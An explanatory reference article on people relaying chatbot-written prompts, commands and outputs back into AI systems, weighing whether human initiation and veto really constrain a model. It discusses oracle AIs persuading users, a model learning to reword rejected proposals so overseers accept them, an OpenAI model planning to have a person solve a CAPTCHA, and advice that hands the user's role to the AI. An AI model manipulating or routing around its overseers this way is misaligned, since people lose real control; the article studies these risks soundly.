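# Model-written prompts and instructions that users feed back into AI systems

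## What it means to relay a model's instructions

A language model, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Relaying means putting a model's text, or the results of acting on it, into a later request to a model with little or no change. The person still sends each request by hand, but a model wrote much of what the request contains, or wrote the instruction that produced it.

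A model-written prompt is text that a model produces and that then serves as the instruction for a later request, to the same model or another. One way to relay such a prompt is to paste it into a new conversation. The blog post *Improving LLM responses by cleaning the context* (2025) describes doing this because long conversations with Claude were using up a subscription's quota. The writer asked Claude to summarise the discussion so far and "add instructions for yourself", then pasted the result into a new chat below a note that the assistant had generated the text. The writer also told Claude "I won't read it", but evidently did, since the post calls the summary interesting. Anthropic, which makes Claude, recommends something similar to programmers. *Best practices*, the guide to its coding tool, suggests letting the model interview the user about a planned feature and write a specification,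 then starting a new session to carry it out.

People also follow a model's plan and report the results back to it. Someone whose home Wi-Fi keeps dropping asks a chatbot for help and gets a numbered list that begins with restarting the router. She restarts it, types "did that, still dropping", and follows the instructions in the reply.

The third practice is to run a command (a line of text that makes a computer do something) that a model suggested, then give the model the output. Programmers do this when they look for faults in code. The simplest test condition in *ChatDBG* (2024), a paper on a debugging tool, resembles a user copying an error report into a chat window and asking for a fix. Usage records would be needed to show how common each practice is among ordinary users.

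### Calls, sessions and context

A chatbot runs as a series of separate calls, although it seems to be present throughout the conversation. A call is one request to a model and the output it returns, and the model does nothing between calls. Anthropic's programmers' guide *Using the Messages API* describes the company's interface as stateless, which means that the caller sends the whole conversation every time. When a user types a tenth message, the chat software also sends the first nine and all the replies. A newer option, still in beta, lets Anthropic's servers hold the conversation for a short time so that the caller sends only what is new, but the model still produces nothing until the next request arrives.

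A session is a series of calls to a model that share one running conversation. A new session starts without that conversation unless a person or program supplies it. The context is all the text a model receives when it produces an output, including standing instructions, every earlier message, and any documents or results from other programs. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, each reply becomes part of the input for the next turn. On Anthropic's newer models, the context can be up to a million tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one).

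A model's own words come back to it in every conversation of more than one turn, even if the user does nothing special. A relaying user moves text where the chat software doesn't, either from one session to another or from the screen to a router or laptop and back. Software can do some of this too. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* explains that when a chat grows too long, the app holds back the user's next message, has Claude summarise the conversation, and replaces the earlier text with the summary. The app does automatically what the blog writer did by pasting.

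The context also does not reliably show who wrote what. Chat software labels each message as coming from the user or the assistant, but according to Anthropic's guide, programmers can write the earlier assistant messages themselves instead of using Claude's. And when someone pastes a model-written prompt into a chat, the software labels it as the user's.

Initiation is the act that causes a call to happen. With a chatbot, a person usually initiates each call by pressing "send", although a timer or another program can also do this. In an agent loop, software runs the action the model has chosen, returns the result to the model and repeats without waiting for a person. A person usually initiates the first call in the loop, and the software initiates the later ones. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) describes current agents as mostly reactive and notes that the usual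 test tasks assume a developer has already decided what needs doing.

### The safety claim

Many people find that difference reassuring. They reason that a system that acts only when someone calls it is limited by its callers, who can decline, delay or stop. Before today's chatbots, writers on AI safety discussed an "oracle", a hypothetical, very capable system that only answers questions. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) reports their argument that such a system can influence the world only through its user.

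The 2017 paper also reports the worry that a sufficiently clever oracle might persuade its user to do things. One precaution it lists is resetting the oracle after each question, so that it cannot persuade someone over a long series of answers. Opening a new session is roughly this kind of reset. A user who pastes in a brief that the model wrote for itself partly undoes the reset, perhaps for an innocent reason such as saving quota.

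The claim about initiation concerns how a model's answers are used, but it is easy to confuse with a claim about what goes on inside the model. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) holds that the safest AI would be strictly non-agentic, meaning roughly that it pursues no goals of its own. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that one could train such a system by never rewarding it for the effects of its answers. They say their guarantees cover goals arising within the predictor and do not rule out its use as part of a larger agentic system. Even if they are right and the predictor has no goals of its own, what people and programs do with its answers would still be an open question, and human initiation is one proposed answer to it.

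*Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes an assistant for the operators of a particle detector at CERN. In the first pilot, the assistant can only look up information. Later it may propose a command, with a plain-language justification and a preview of the low-level operations, but nothing runs until the operator confirms. Separate software also compares the command with the current state of the equipment and blocks it if a safety condition fails, so safety does not depend only on the operator's confirmation.

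Their caution seems right, because the claim combines a fact about machinery with an assumption about people. The fact is that the model produces nothing between calls. The assumption is that whoever makes the next call brings a decision of their own to it. Relaying leaves the fact as it was and puts the assumption in doubt. (Whether a model and a relaying user together amount to an agent is a separate dispute.)

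### A debugging exchange

Suppose a friend sends a short photo-sorting program to a woman who has never used a command line. She tells a chatbot that she wants to run `sort_photos.py` on her laptop, and the model replies with a command, `python3 sort_photos.py`. She runs it, and the computer prints a few lines that end in `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'PIL'`. She pastes these lines into the chat without comment, and the model replies with another command, `python3 -m pip install Pillow`.

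The exchange has four turns and two calls to the model. The user wrote the first turn, and the model wrote the second and fourth. The third turn has the user's label because she sent it, but its text was printed by Python, the software that runs the friend's program. She ran a command the model had written, copied the result and sent it. At the second call, the only text in the context that she wrote is therefore the one sentence from her first turn.

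Software can do all of that. *Keep the Conversation Going* (2023) describes ChatRepair, a tool that asks ChatGPT to fix a bug, tests the proposed fix and sends any failure back. In one example, ChatGPT's first fix referred to `NoObjectType`, which did not exist where the code needed it. The tool combined the original prompt, the faulty fix and the error message into a new prompt, and the second fix resolved the error. *ChatDBG* has a mode called "Take the Wheel", in which the model issues its own debugging commands, up to 12 in a run. Where such software exists, it can replace the photograph owner as a messenger. However, it cannot decline to pass a message on as she can, and the safety claim depends on her ability to decline.

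### Four questions about a person's part

We can judge how much of a call belongs to the person who made it by asking who chose its timing and content, whether the person could refuse, and whether the person understood it. This division is this reference's own, though parts of it have precedents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks AI systems by whether the human or the system controls what is done, when and how. In its multi-step agent, the human decides only which functions exist, and the system chooses which to use and when, then carries them out. However, the scale describes the program and doesn't cover a person outside it who carries out its suggestions by hand. The questions about refusal and understanding are closer to the law on oversight. As summarized in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi,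 2026), the European Union's AI Act calls for overseers to be able to interpret a system's outputs and to intervene, override or disregard them.

Applied to the two calls in the photograph example, the questions give these answers:

| Question | First call (the goal) | Second call (the pasted error) |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | The user chose it | The user chose it |
| Content | The user wrote it | Python wrote the new text, after a command from the model; the user chose only to send it |
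| Refusal | She could have asked nothing | She could have stopped, and left her photographs unsorted |
| Understanding | She knew what she was asking for | She knew that something had failed, but not what `PIL` is |

Only the first row is the same for both calls. She could have gone to lunch before pasting the error, and the model would have produced nothing in the meantime, so the safety claim is fully correct about delay. But by the second call she has very little control over the content and very little understanding of it. Her next step, running `pip install`, may matter more than either call, because it downloads other people's code from a public index onto her laptop, where the friend's program will run it. Pillow is the right library here, but she cannot tell that from its name, which does not match the one in the error message.

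Some designs further reduce the person's share in writing a message. *Exploring Interaction Patterns for Debugging* (2024) discusses coding assistants that display suggested follow-ups, lines the assistant predicts the user might want to say next. A user who clicks on one chooses when to send a message and which of a few suggestions to send, but a model wrote the message that goes out in the user's name.

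The answers can differ in other ways too. An office worker whose manager has told her to enter whatever the planning software recommends may understand every recommendation but be unable to refuse it. Someone who writes a careful prompt and schedules it to run each morning has full control of the content but may be asleep when it runs.

Refusal is the hardest of the four to judge from outside. The photograph owner, like any chatbot user, can always refuse by closing the window, but the claim requires that she would refuse if the command were a bad one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that people in the loop tend to trust a system more than it deserves, which is known as automation bias, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that having an overseer present does not make the oversight reliable. How often people refuse bad instructions is a question for experiments.

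### Relaying and taking advice

Not every use of a chatbot is relaying. A person can ask a model for advice, weigh the answer against what she already knows, and decide how much of it, if any, to act on. If she writes again, her message reflects her own judgment. Most people would call that consulting a source, like consulting a handbook or a relative.

It is hard to say where relaying stops and deciding begins. The photograph owner could have pasted the error and added that she would prefer not to install anything new. She could have asked what Pillow is before running the second command, or looked it up elsewhere. Each of these would add a little more of her own input, but none by itself would turn her from a relayer into a decision-maker. The phrase "little or no change" in the definition of relaying is vague because the practice has no sharp boundary.

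Real conversations mix relaying with independent judgment. *What Characteristics Make ChatGPT Effective for Software Issue Resolution?* (2025) examined ChatGPT conversations that developers had shared on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code and discuss faults in it. In the helpful conversations, the developers' prompts contained more error messages and code snippets, which are typical of relaying. One of the unhelpful conversations includes the message "the zip file name is wrong dimwit". The developer who wrote it had exercised judgment by checking the model's suggestion against the facts. The figures in *ChatDBG* also suggest that the content of the request matters. The tool's success rate rose to 67% with questions specific to the error, and to 85% with one more step of dialogue. But those trials measured working fixes, and a better question makes a fix more likely whether or not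 the person asking it is thinking independently.

Existing scales of human involvement don't describe the relayer well. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) orders the user's possible roles by increasing agent autonomy, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. Someone who types every command herself looks like an operator, the role in which the human does the most. But if the model chose all the commands, her actual contribution is closer to an approver's.

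The amount of rewording doesn't settle the matter either. An experienced programmer running the same photograph program might also paste the error without comment, because she knew exactly what it meant and wanted the install command without looking it up. Her conversation log would look the same as the beginner's, but she would have understood the call and could easily have turned down the reply.

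## Does a tool with a relaying user amount to an agent?

The argument over tools and agents is older than today's chatbots. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a small research group that studied the dangers of very capable AI. One of his objections was that the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

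Karnofsky described the difference between an agent and a tool as two short programs. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then executes that action, while the tool summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely results and the other actions that scored well. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver can follow the route, change the settings or ignore it, and Karnofsky saw no reason for the program to trick her, since it has no goal that her choice would serve. He expected an AI of this kind to be far safer than one that carried out its own plans.

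### The person who reads the output

Karnofsky's argument depends on the user considering the alternatives and consequences his tool would lay out, then deciding what to do. In the debugging exchange, the photograph owner received only one command, `python3 -m pip install Pillow`, without alternatives or an explanation of its effects. A chatbot can provide these when asked, but a user who only relays its instructions doesn't ask for them.

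He did expect people to check less over time. He wrote that developers could let the program skip some steps of human review once it was clear that those steps worked. But he was thinking of proposals to collect more data, and of a deliberate decision after testing, whereas a relaying user may stop checking without deciding to.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that acts in the world only by answering questions, and found that even this presents considerable challenges. Karnofsky complained that the paper's oracle was an agent trapped in a box, whereas his tool had no aims to contain. An oracle's reader may have to resist an answer that the system chose for its effect on her, while a tool's reader only has to understand the answer. But the difference between those jobs is small. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to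 Be Agent AIs*, reports a warning from Armstrong that a summary might leave out a drawback that matters to people, or present a plan in the most attractive light. That could happen without any intention to deceive, and the tool's reader would be no better placed to spot it than the oracle's.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied to Karnofsky that the program also has to choose its summary. To explain a plan well, it needs a model of the reader and a standard for preferring one explanation to another, and the obvious standards can go wrong. If the program chooses whichever explanation leads to the best result, it may choose a false one. If it selects only for accurate predictions, the reader's reaction to an accurate prediction may cause harm. He also doubted that readers could check very much. A chess program's reason for a move is a search through a vast number of positions,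 and nobody can tell by looking at a DNA sequence that the resulting protein will fold as promised. Yudkowsky wrote that he had given substantial thought to what a person's approval of a machine's suggestion adds, but had not got far in stating it precisely.

Gwern's essay answers Karnofsky differently, treating the person reading a tool's output mainly as a bottleneck. The more people trust a tool, the less they check its answers before acting on them. People are also slow. If a human accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, even infinitely fast software cannot make the whole system more than twice as fast. Similarly, if a relaying user takes up nine minutes of every ten-minute step, the loop runs at a tenth of the speed it could reach without her. Gwern expects competition to remove such people from the loop, and argues that agents will also learn better than tools because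 they can choose which data to gather and which experiments to run.

Gwern's chess example is the hardest to reconcile with the assumption that more human input means more safety. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, teams increasingly won because the human on the other side made mistakes, even mouse slips, that their program could exploit. A player who faithfully relayed every move the program chose would have avoided some of those losses. However, chess has a fixed goal everyone agrees on. The photograph owner decides what should be done with her photographs, so overruling the model is not a mistake in the way that a bad chess move is.

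*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool's advice could undo this arrangement. Suppose a user asks a tool for the best plan that fits within her resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better at the job than anything else she has, so the best plan could be to let the AI do it. If she relayed that advice faithfully, she would be helping the AI take over her role.

### Replacing the software with a person

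Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already discussed how easily a tool becomes an agent, in emails the year before the critique. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute, argued that a question-answering system is unstable because anyone could connect it to a trivial "master" program. The master would query the system for the action that best served some measurable goal, carry it out and repeat. In his example, the master kept querying the system for which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not drive your car unless you connect the car to it, which he thought was neither easy nor tempting to a reasonable person. When pressed, he agreed that adding such a loop would probably turn the system into one that acts.

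Hooking things up has since become both easy and tempting. An agent loop is a master program in Tallinn's sense, and developers now sell coding tools that contain one. Nothing in his argument requires the master to be a program, though, and that gives the equivalence argument:

1. Start with an agent loop. At each step the model receives the text so far and produces an action, such as a command. Software runs the action and adds the result to the text.
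2. Take out the software that runs the actions. Put in a person who carries out every action exactly as written and copies back every result.
3. The model receives the same text as before, so it produces the same next action.
4. The person carries out that action as well, and step 3 applies again to the new result.
5. Both systems therefore produce the same sequence of actions, with the same effects. If the first is an agent because of what it does, so is the second.

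Let *h* be the text so far, *M* the model and *E* the laptop or other environment. At each step, the model produces an action *a* = *M*(*h*), the environment returns a result *o* = *E*(*a*), and both are added to *h*. A perfectly compliant executor, whether a person or a program, passes *a* to *E* unchanged. Models usually pick their words with some randomness, so "the same sequence" means the same possible sequences with the same probabilities. People are slower than software, so a login code that expires after a minute would break the match.

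Developers can build the substitution into their software. Many models can call functions. The developer gives the model a list of named operations, each with a description, and the model can write a request to use one. These operations usually do things like search files or run code, but a developer can also register a function called `ask_person`, described as sending a question or instruction to a human. When the model calls this function, the software shows the text on someone's screen, waits, and returns whatever she types. Her answer enters the context as a function result, in the same format as the output of a file search.

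In this design, the model's output starts the exchange with the person, whereas in an ordinary chat the person starts it. Unlike the photograph owner, she doesn't control the timing, but she can still refuse to answer, and the software will then wait or give up. Many developers add such a function for good reasons, so that the model can get guidance when a task is unclear. It is a weaker safeguard than a permission prompt because it runs only when the model calls it, whereas a permission prompt appears before every action of a certain kind.

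The model may also find a person to use whom no one has registered. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, mentions an OpenAI model that devised a plan to have a person solve a CAPTCHA, a test websites use to keep programs out. The page cites this as evidence that AIs behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective.

The equivalence argument is valid, but it applies only to a person who would carry out every command. A user who has carried out twenty harmless commands may look like the person in step 2, but her log doesn't show whether she would also carry out a twenty-first that erased her disk. A script in her place would run `rm -rf` on her photographs, while she might well stop to ask what the command does.

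The argument also concerns the whole system. It treats a model with a compliant person as equivalent to a model with compliant software, without identifying which part of either system has a goal. Someone who denies that the software version is an agent can accept all five steps and deny that the human version is one too. Deciding whether either system is an agent requires a definition of "agent".

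### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects on the world. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the system observes. A rock that happens to fit a pipe can block water very well, but it would sit there just the same if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

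Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and the mouse slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it heads left, the probability is 0.30. Now suppose the experimenters start putting the cheese mostly on the left and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches direction, that is evidence that it chooses its direction to get the cheese. The experimenters would learn nothing from moving the cheese once without warning, since a mouse trying to get the cheese would still go right.

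As a further check, the experimenters could break the link between the mouse's choice and where it ends up, and let the mouse also learn that its choice no longer matters. If the mouse had been choosing for the sake of the cheese, its choice should then stop depending on where the cheese is. If the choice still tracked the cheese, something other than its consequences must explain why.

A thermostat is not an agent by this definition. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on as the room got colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful actions) the same way, because the training process adapts to the consequences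 of actions, while the finished policy is frozen and generally does not.

A chatbot's policy is also frozen in this sense, at least between versions. On that reading, the chatbot alone would usually fail the test, and the chatbot together with its training might pass. Yet Kenton and colleagues also note that a human is easy to test, because one can tell her in ordinary language that her actions now have different consequences. One can tell a chatbot this too. If the photograph owner wrote that `pip install` was set up to erase files on her laptop, the model would probably suggest something else. This is a change of policy if "policy" means the model's behaviour towards this laptop, but not if it means the rule that turns text into replies, which has stayed the same. The first meaning seems more useful for someone who wants to know what the model will do to the laptop, but it makes the test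 rather easy to pass.

Suppose a mischievous friend has altered the laptop so that `pip install` fails with "permission denied". The photograph owner pastes the message, the model suggests another command, and she runs it. The pair has adapted to a change in the effects of its actions, but that alone doesn't show that the pair is an agent. Someone following a router's troubleshooting leaflet also forms a closed loop with it, restarting the router and going to step 2 if the connection still drops. Yet the leaflet has no goal, and its first step would still be a restart even if restarting this particular router wiped its settings. A closed loop shows only that results affect the next instruction. Long tables of errors and fixes could produce the same behavior, and a model that has learned which fixes usually follow which errors might be doing something similar.

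It would be more informative to break the link between the model's answer and its effect. Someone could paste the same error and tell the model that the question comes from a printed exercise, so nobody will run the answer. A chatbot would plausibly suggest installing Pillow anyway. If so, its choice of that command does not depend on what the command will do to anybody's laptop, and in that narrow case the model looks more like the leaflet than the mouse. This result in one routine exchange would not show that the model never pursues outcomes, particularly on long tasks where it can adapt over many steps.

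The photograph owner herself passes the test easily. Suppose the install works, but the sorting program then silently moves half her photographs to a folder she can't find. Nothing in the text reveals this, so the model can't adapt to it. She opens the album, sees that photographs are missing and stops following instructions. The model deals with the errors the laptop prints, but the pair responds to missing photographs only because she notices and cares. If she did nothing but paste what the screen prints, the pair would carry on despite the missing photographs.

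Kenton and colleagues also analyse a case close to relaying. In a standard design for reinforcement learning, a "critic" estimates the reward that each possible action would bring, and an "actor" chooses an action by following the critic's advice. They model the critic's only goal as making accurate estimates and the actor's only goal as following advice. The actor therefore responds to changes in the critic's advice, and not directly to changes in how actions affect the world. According to Kenton and colleagues, an analyst who left out the actor as a mere conduit would wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world or its reward. Modelled properly, the system contains two agents, or one agent when viewed in less detail, and it does try to influence the world and its reward.

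A user who always follows a model's advice resembles the actor. The comparison suggests that an accurate adviser and an obedient follower can together pursue a goal that neither pursues alone, and that the follower's habit of taking the top-rated option is crucial to this. But in the example, the design sets the reward and so fixes what counts as success. With a chatbot, the user usually defines success, in a sentence such as "I want to sort my photographs".

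Training complicates the answer. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommendation system that uses a model of its users to optimise predicted clicks. If developers built that model from past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would lead the trained system to recommend different things, and the system would be influencing people in a goal-directed way even though nobody meant it to. A chatbot whose developers rewarded it when users followed its advice would raise the same concern about the relaying user. Gwern makes a related point about Google Maps, Karnofsky's own example, and half-seriously calls it a "secret agent". Its drivers become "appendages" of the tool, the company presumably tests versions on them to increase use, and their movements feed back into the next recommendations. In both cases, the adaptation that looks like an aim comes from what a company does with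 the results of millions of exchanges rather than from any single exchange.

### How much a relaying user adds

Information theory gives one way to measure the relayer's contribution. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If one answer is much likelier, the answer carries less information, because an observer could usually have guessed it. For a person who says yes with probability *p*, the amount is

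*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

A user might paste the model's text verbatim and decide only whether to send it. If she sends it half the time, each decision contributes up to 1 bit of information. If she sends it 95% of the time, each contributes up to 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.32, or about 0.29 bit. Over twenty steps that comes to less than 6 bits, about as much as a single choice from 53 equally likely messages.

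The figure is a maximum, because an observer who has read the conversation may be able to predict some of her refusals. If she refuses every command that contains the word "delete" and sends everything else, he can predict every decision and she scores zero. That is odd, because her rule is sensible and a user who refused at random would score higher. The measure also leaves out the timing of her messages and the goal she typed at the start.

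A user who rarely refuses a command can still decide what happens. Suppose that one command in a hundred would destroy the photographs, and compare two users who each refuse five commands in every hundred. One refuses at random, so the destructive command gets past her 95% of the time. The other always refuses the destructive command, along with four harmless ones. An observer who can't tell which commands are dangerous would measure 0.29 bit per step for both users. The difference that protects the photographs is in how much a refusal reveals about whether the command was destructive, which is zero for the random user and only about 0.04 bit per step for the careful one.

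A user who follows nearly all of a model's instructions may still be acting as a check on it. If nearly all the instructions are good, a perfect overseer would approve nearly all of them. A high rate of compliance is worrying only alongside evidence about how the user handles bad instructions, which has to come from experiments.

A loop does weaken a veto, though, because refusing a command leaves the goal in place. The model receives the refusal as more text and may suggest another route, which could have the same fault. A user who catches a bad step 90% of the time will let through at least one of five differently worded versions about 41% of the time, if her chances of catching each are independent. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose decisions a human can override, and show that it would generally do worse if it ignored how the overrides work. A system that adapts to them might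 propose fewer things its user would reject, which is what she wants, or it might learn to describe the same things in ways she accepts. She can't tell which has happened from the veto alone.

### Reasons to count the user as independent

The user normally set the goal. The photograph owner wanted her photographs in order before any model was involved, and every command in the exchange makes sense only because of that goal. The equivalence argument doesn't refute this, because it replaces the user with a script only after the goal has been set. She can also decide that the goal has been met or that it was a bad idea, which a script that only relays messages cannot do.

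A relaying user can end the loop by walking away. If she gets bored, goes to bed or is puzzled, the model produces nothing more, whether or not she has noticed a problem. An agent loop, by contrast, continues until it finishes, reaches a limit, or someone notices that something is wrong and stops it.

The photograph owner's slowness, which Gwern counts as a disadvantage, also gives her time to notice damage. In the trading systems that Gwern describes, losses can mount before anyone works out what has gone wrong. If a step takes ten minutes, she can open the album and check whether her pictures are still there. She can also phone the friend who wrote the program, who knows which library it needs. That conversation doesn't reach the model unless she types it in, so it gives her evidence that the model didn't write and can't shape. Karnofsky put particular weight on oversight by other people.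 He told Tallinn that his Google Maps style of AI would be dangerous in greedy or malicious hands, but that he thought it safe with a well-meaning user who was willing to let others put checks on her.

These are real differences from a script, and the equivalence argument works only by assuming that the person never uses them. But in practice some protect more than others. Setting the goal gives little protection when the harm comes from one of the steps, since a person who wants tidy photographs can still install the wrong library. Consulting others helps only if she has some reason to do it. Stopping by default is the most robust because it doesn't depend on her judgement, although it is weakest for a person who badly wants the job finished and pastes each result within seconds.

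On this account, a model and a relaying user can do whatever the corresponding agent loop can do, as long as the user keeps complying. Unlike the loop, the pair includes a person who might hesitate. The causal definition does not cover whether the user is legally or morally the author of what the pair does.

### People who act on a non-agentic system

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes "Scientist AI", a strictly non-agentic system that takes Karnofsky's hope much further than Google Maps did. It is meant to explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would express uncertainty, so the system would attach a probability to its answer instead of giving a confident instruction.

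Suppose the photograph owner had such a system. She could list six commands, ask how likely each was to get the sorting program running, and run the most likely one. If that failed, she could report the result and ask again. She would be the actor and the system the critic, and the loop would pursue her goal even though the system had none. The later paper by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues allows for this kind of use.

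If the design worked as intended, the system would have no stake in what the user did next, so it would not slant its answers to keep her going. That would still remove one worry of Yudkowsky and the writers on oracles, and it would make her obedience less dangerous than obedience to a system with such a stake. But the design would not improve her questions. A user in a hurry to sort her photographs might ask "Will this command get rid of the error?" and not "Will this command change anything else on my laptop?", though the two could have very different answers.

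## When law and philosophy treat an act as a person's own

Judges have long had to decide who is responsible when one person makes an act possible and another carries it out. For example, one person supplies a drug or a plan, another uses it, and someone is harmed. The court must then decide whether the supplier caused the harm or only gave the other person the chance to cause it.

The entry on legal causation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this inquiry into two stages. A court first asks, roughly, whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. That test covers far too many people. If the photograph owner's pictures disappeared, the causes would include the friend who sent her the sorting program and the shop that sold her the laptop. The second stage therefore limits how far responsibility reaches. One limit is the intervening act, in which someone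 else's decision breaks the chain of causation.

H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the classic account of that limit in *Causation in the Law*. They wrote that a second person's intervention normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility if it is "free, deliberate, and informed". Lawyers often shorten the rule to those three words, but it also requires that the second person intend to exploit the situation the first created and not act in concert with the first.

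Hart and Honoré argued that legal causation rests on distinctions people already make in ordinary life, as Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law*. If a camper leaves matches on a table and a passer-by uses them to burn down a barn, most of us would say that the passer-by burned it down. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, draws on experimental psychology to argue that people do treat choices as special when they pick out causes. This is good evidence about how people assign responsibility, but much weaker evidence about who could have prevented the harm.

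### Knowing what you are taking

The leading English case is *R v Kennedy (No 2)*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 2007. According to the agreed facts, reproduced in the blog post *Causing trouble* (2007), Kennedy prepared a dose of heroin for Marco Bosque and handed him the syringe. Bosque injected himself and died. The Lords had to decide when a supplier in Kennedy's position is guilty of manslaughter, and answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." Bosque knew what he was doing and chose to inject the heroin Kennedy had prepared.

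The Lords also overruled an earlier decision against a man who had held a belt tight around a drug user's arm during the injection, because even that much help did not make the injection his act. The Lords quoted the lawyer Glanville Williams, who said that urging someone to do a thing may make them far more likely to do it, but does not cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on a stove causes it to boil.

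A chatbot that writes a command ready to paste contributes about as much as Kennedy did. By the Lords' reasoning, the final act is not the supplier's, even if the supplier did most of the preparation, as long as the person who performs it understands it and is free to refuse. But they listed exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people not fully responsible for their actions, and for duress, necessity, deception and mistake.

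In *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the Court of Appeal considered how much a person has to know for the law to treat an act as their own. A jury had convicted Field in 2019 of murdering Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher who believed that Field loved him. Farquhar had died after drinking strong whisky and taking a sedative, Dalmane. The trial judge told the jury that Farquhar's decision to drink was informed only if he knew that Field meant the whisky to kill him. An earlier panel of appeal judges had approved this instruction, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him.

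The 2026 panel disagreed, because the swimmer goes in because of the promise, whereas no evidence showed that Farquhar drank because he expected Field to look after him. Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky. The judges quashed the conviction and ordered a retrial, and the Supreme Court later upheld their decision. According to LBC's *Church warden jailed over murder of retired teacher to face retrial*, Lord Leggatt said that a supplier's intention doesn't affect whether the drinker's decision is informed, because it doesn't change what the drink will do.

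The Court of Appeal said that if Field had secretly given Farquhar the sedative, Farquhar could not have made an informed decision to take it. His decision to drink the whisky would not have been fully informed either, since the sedative made the whisky much more dangerous. The trial judge had not asked the jury to decide whether Field gave him the sedative secretly.

This distinction applies fairly well to relaying. Writers on oracles worried about a system that chooses its answers for their effect on the reader. Under the reasoning in *Field*, a user who knows exactly what a command will do makes an informed choice even if the system had an undisclosed aim in suggesting it. A command with an effect she can't see is more like the sedative. If she runs a command because the model wrongly assured her that she could undo it, her position is much like the swimmer's. Someone worried about safety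 would still want to know about a hidden aim, since it would also affect the model's later suggestions.

These are rulings about homicide in one country, and in *Kennedy* the Lords warned against applying a single idea of causation mechanically in every context. *Causing trouble* points out that where using heroin is itself a crime, a supplier like Kennedy could be guilty of helping someone commit it. The cases are more useful for sorting kinds of relaying than for predicting how a court would rule in a case involving a laptop.

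### People used as instruments

Under the opposite doctrine, innocent agency, the person who performs the act doesn't know what they are doing, and the law attributes the act to whoever is using them. The Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency*, part of an Australian guide to criminal law, illustrates this with the nineteenth-century English case of *Michael*. A mother who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a vial of poison, told her it was medicine and asked her to give it to the baby. The nurse didn't, but her five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose. The doctrine attributes the boy's act to the baby's mother.

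The nurse is a better comparison than the child for a user who relays a model's text. If she had given the dose, she would have been an adult of sound mind acting freely and deliberately, who lacked only the knowledge that it was poison. The decision to poison the baby would still have been the mother's.

### Three people and one command

Suppose three people each ask a chatbot how to free up space on a drive they share with their families. Each gets the command `rm -r /Volumes/Family/Photos`, which on a Mac deletes the Photos folder and its contents without moving them to the Trash. All three run it, and each deletes a sister's only copies of her photos.

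Ruth, a programmer, reads the command, knows what it does and decides that she wants the space more than the pictures. The reasoning in *Kennedy* applies fully to her. The chatbot supplied the command, but deleting the folder was her act, and her sister should complain to Ruth.

The photograph owner can't read the command, and the chatbot has told her that it clears out temporary files. She resembles the nurse with the vial. She freely chose to run the command, but she did not choose to delete her sister's pictures. If the chatbot hadn't described the command, her position would be a little weaker, because she would have known that she didn't understand what she was running and could have asked about it.

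Tom is as experienced as Ruth and would have understood the command at a glance, but he didn't read it. The chatbot had already given him twenty harmless commands, and he pasted this one as he had pasted the others. Tom is the hard case because he acted freely and deliberately, but without knowing what the command would do, which he could easily have found out.

If "informed" means what a person actually knew, Tom's case is like the nurse's. He would then be better off for not having looked, which seems perverse. If it means what he could easily have known, his case is like Ruth's, although, like the photograph owner, he didn't decide to delete the pictures. *Field* doesn't settle the matter either, because on the prosecution's account Farquhar had no idea that there was a sedative to ask about, whereas Tom knew there was a command he hadn't read.

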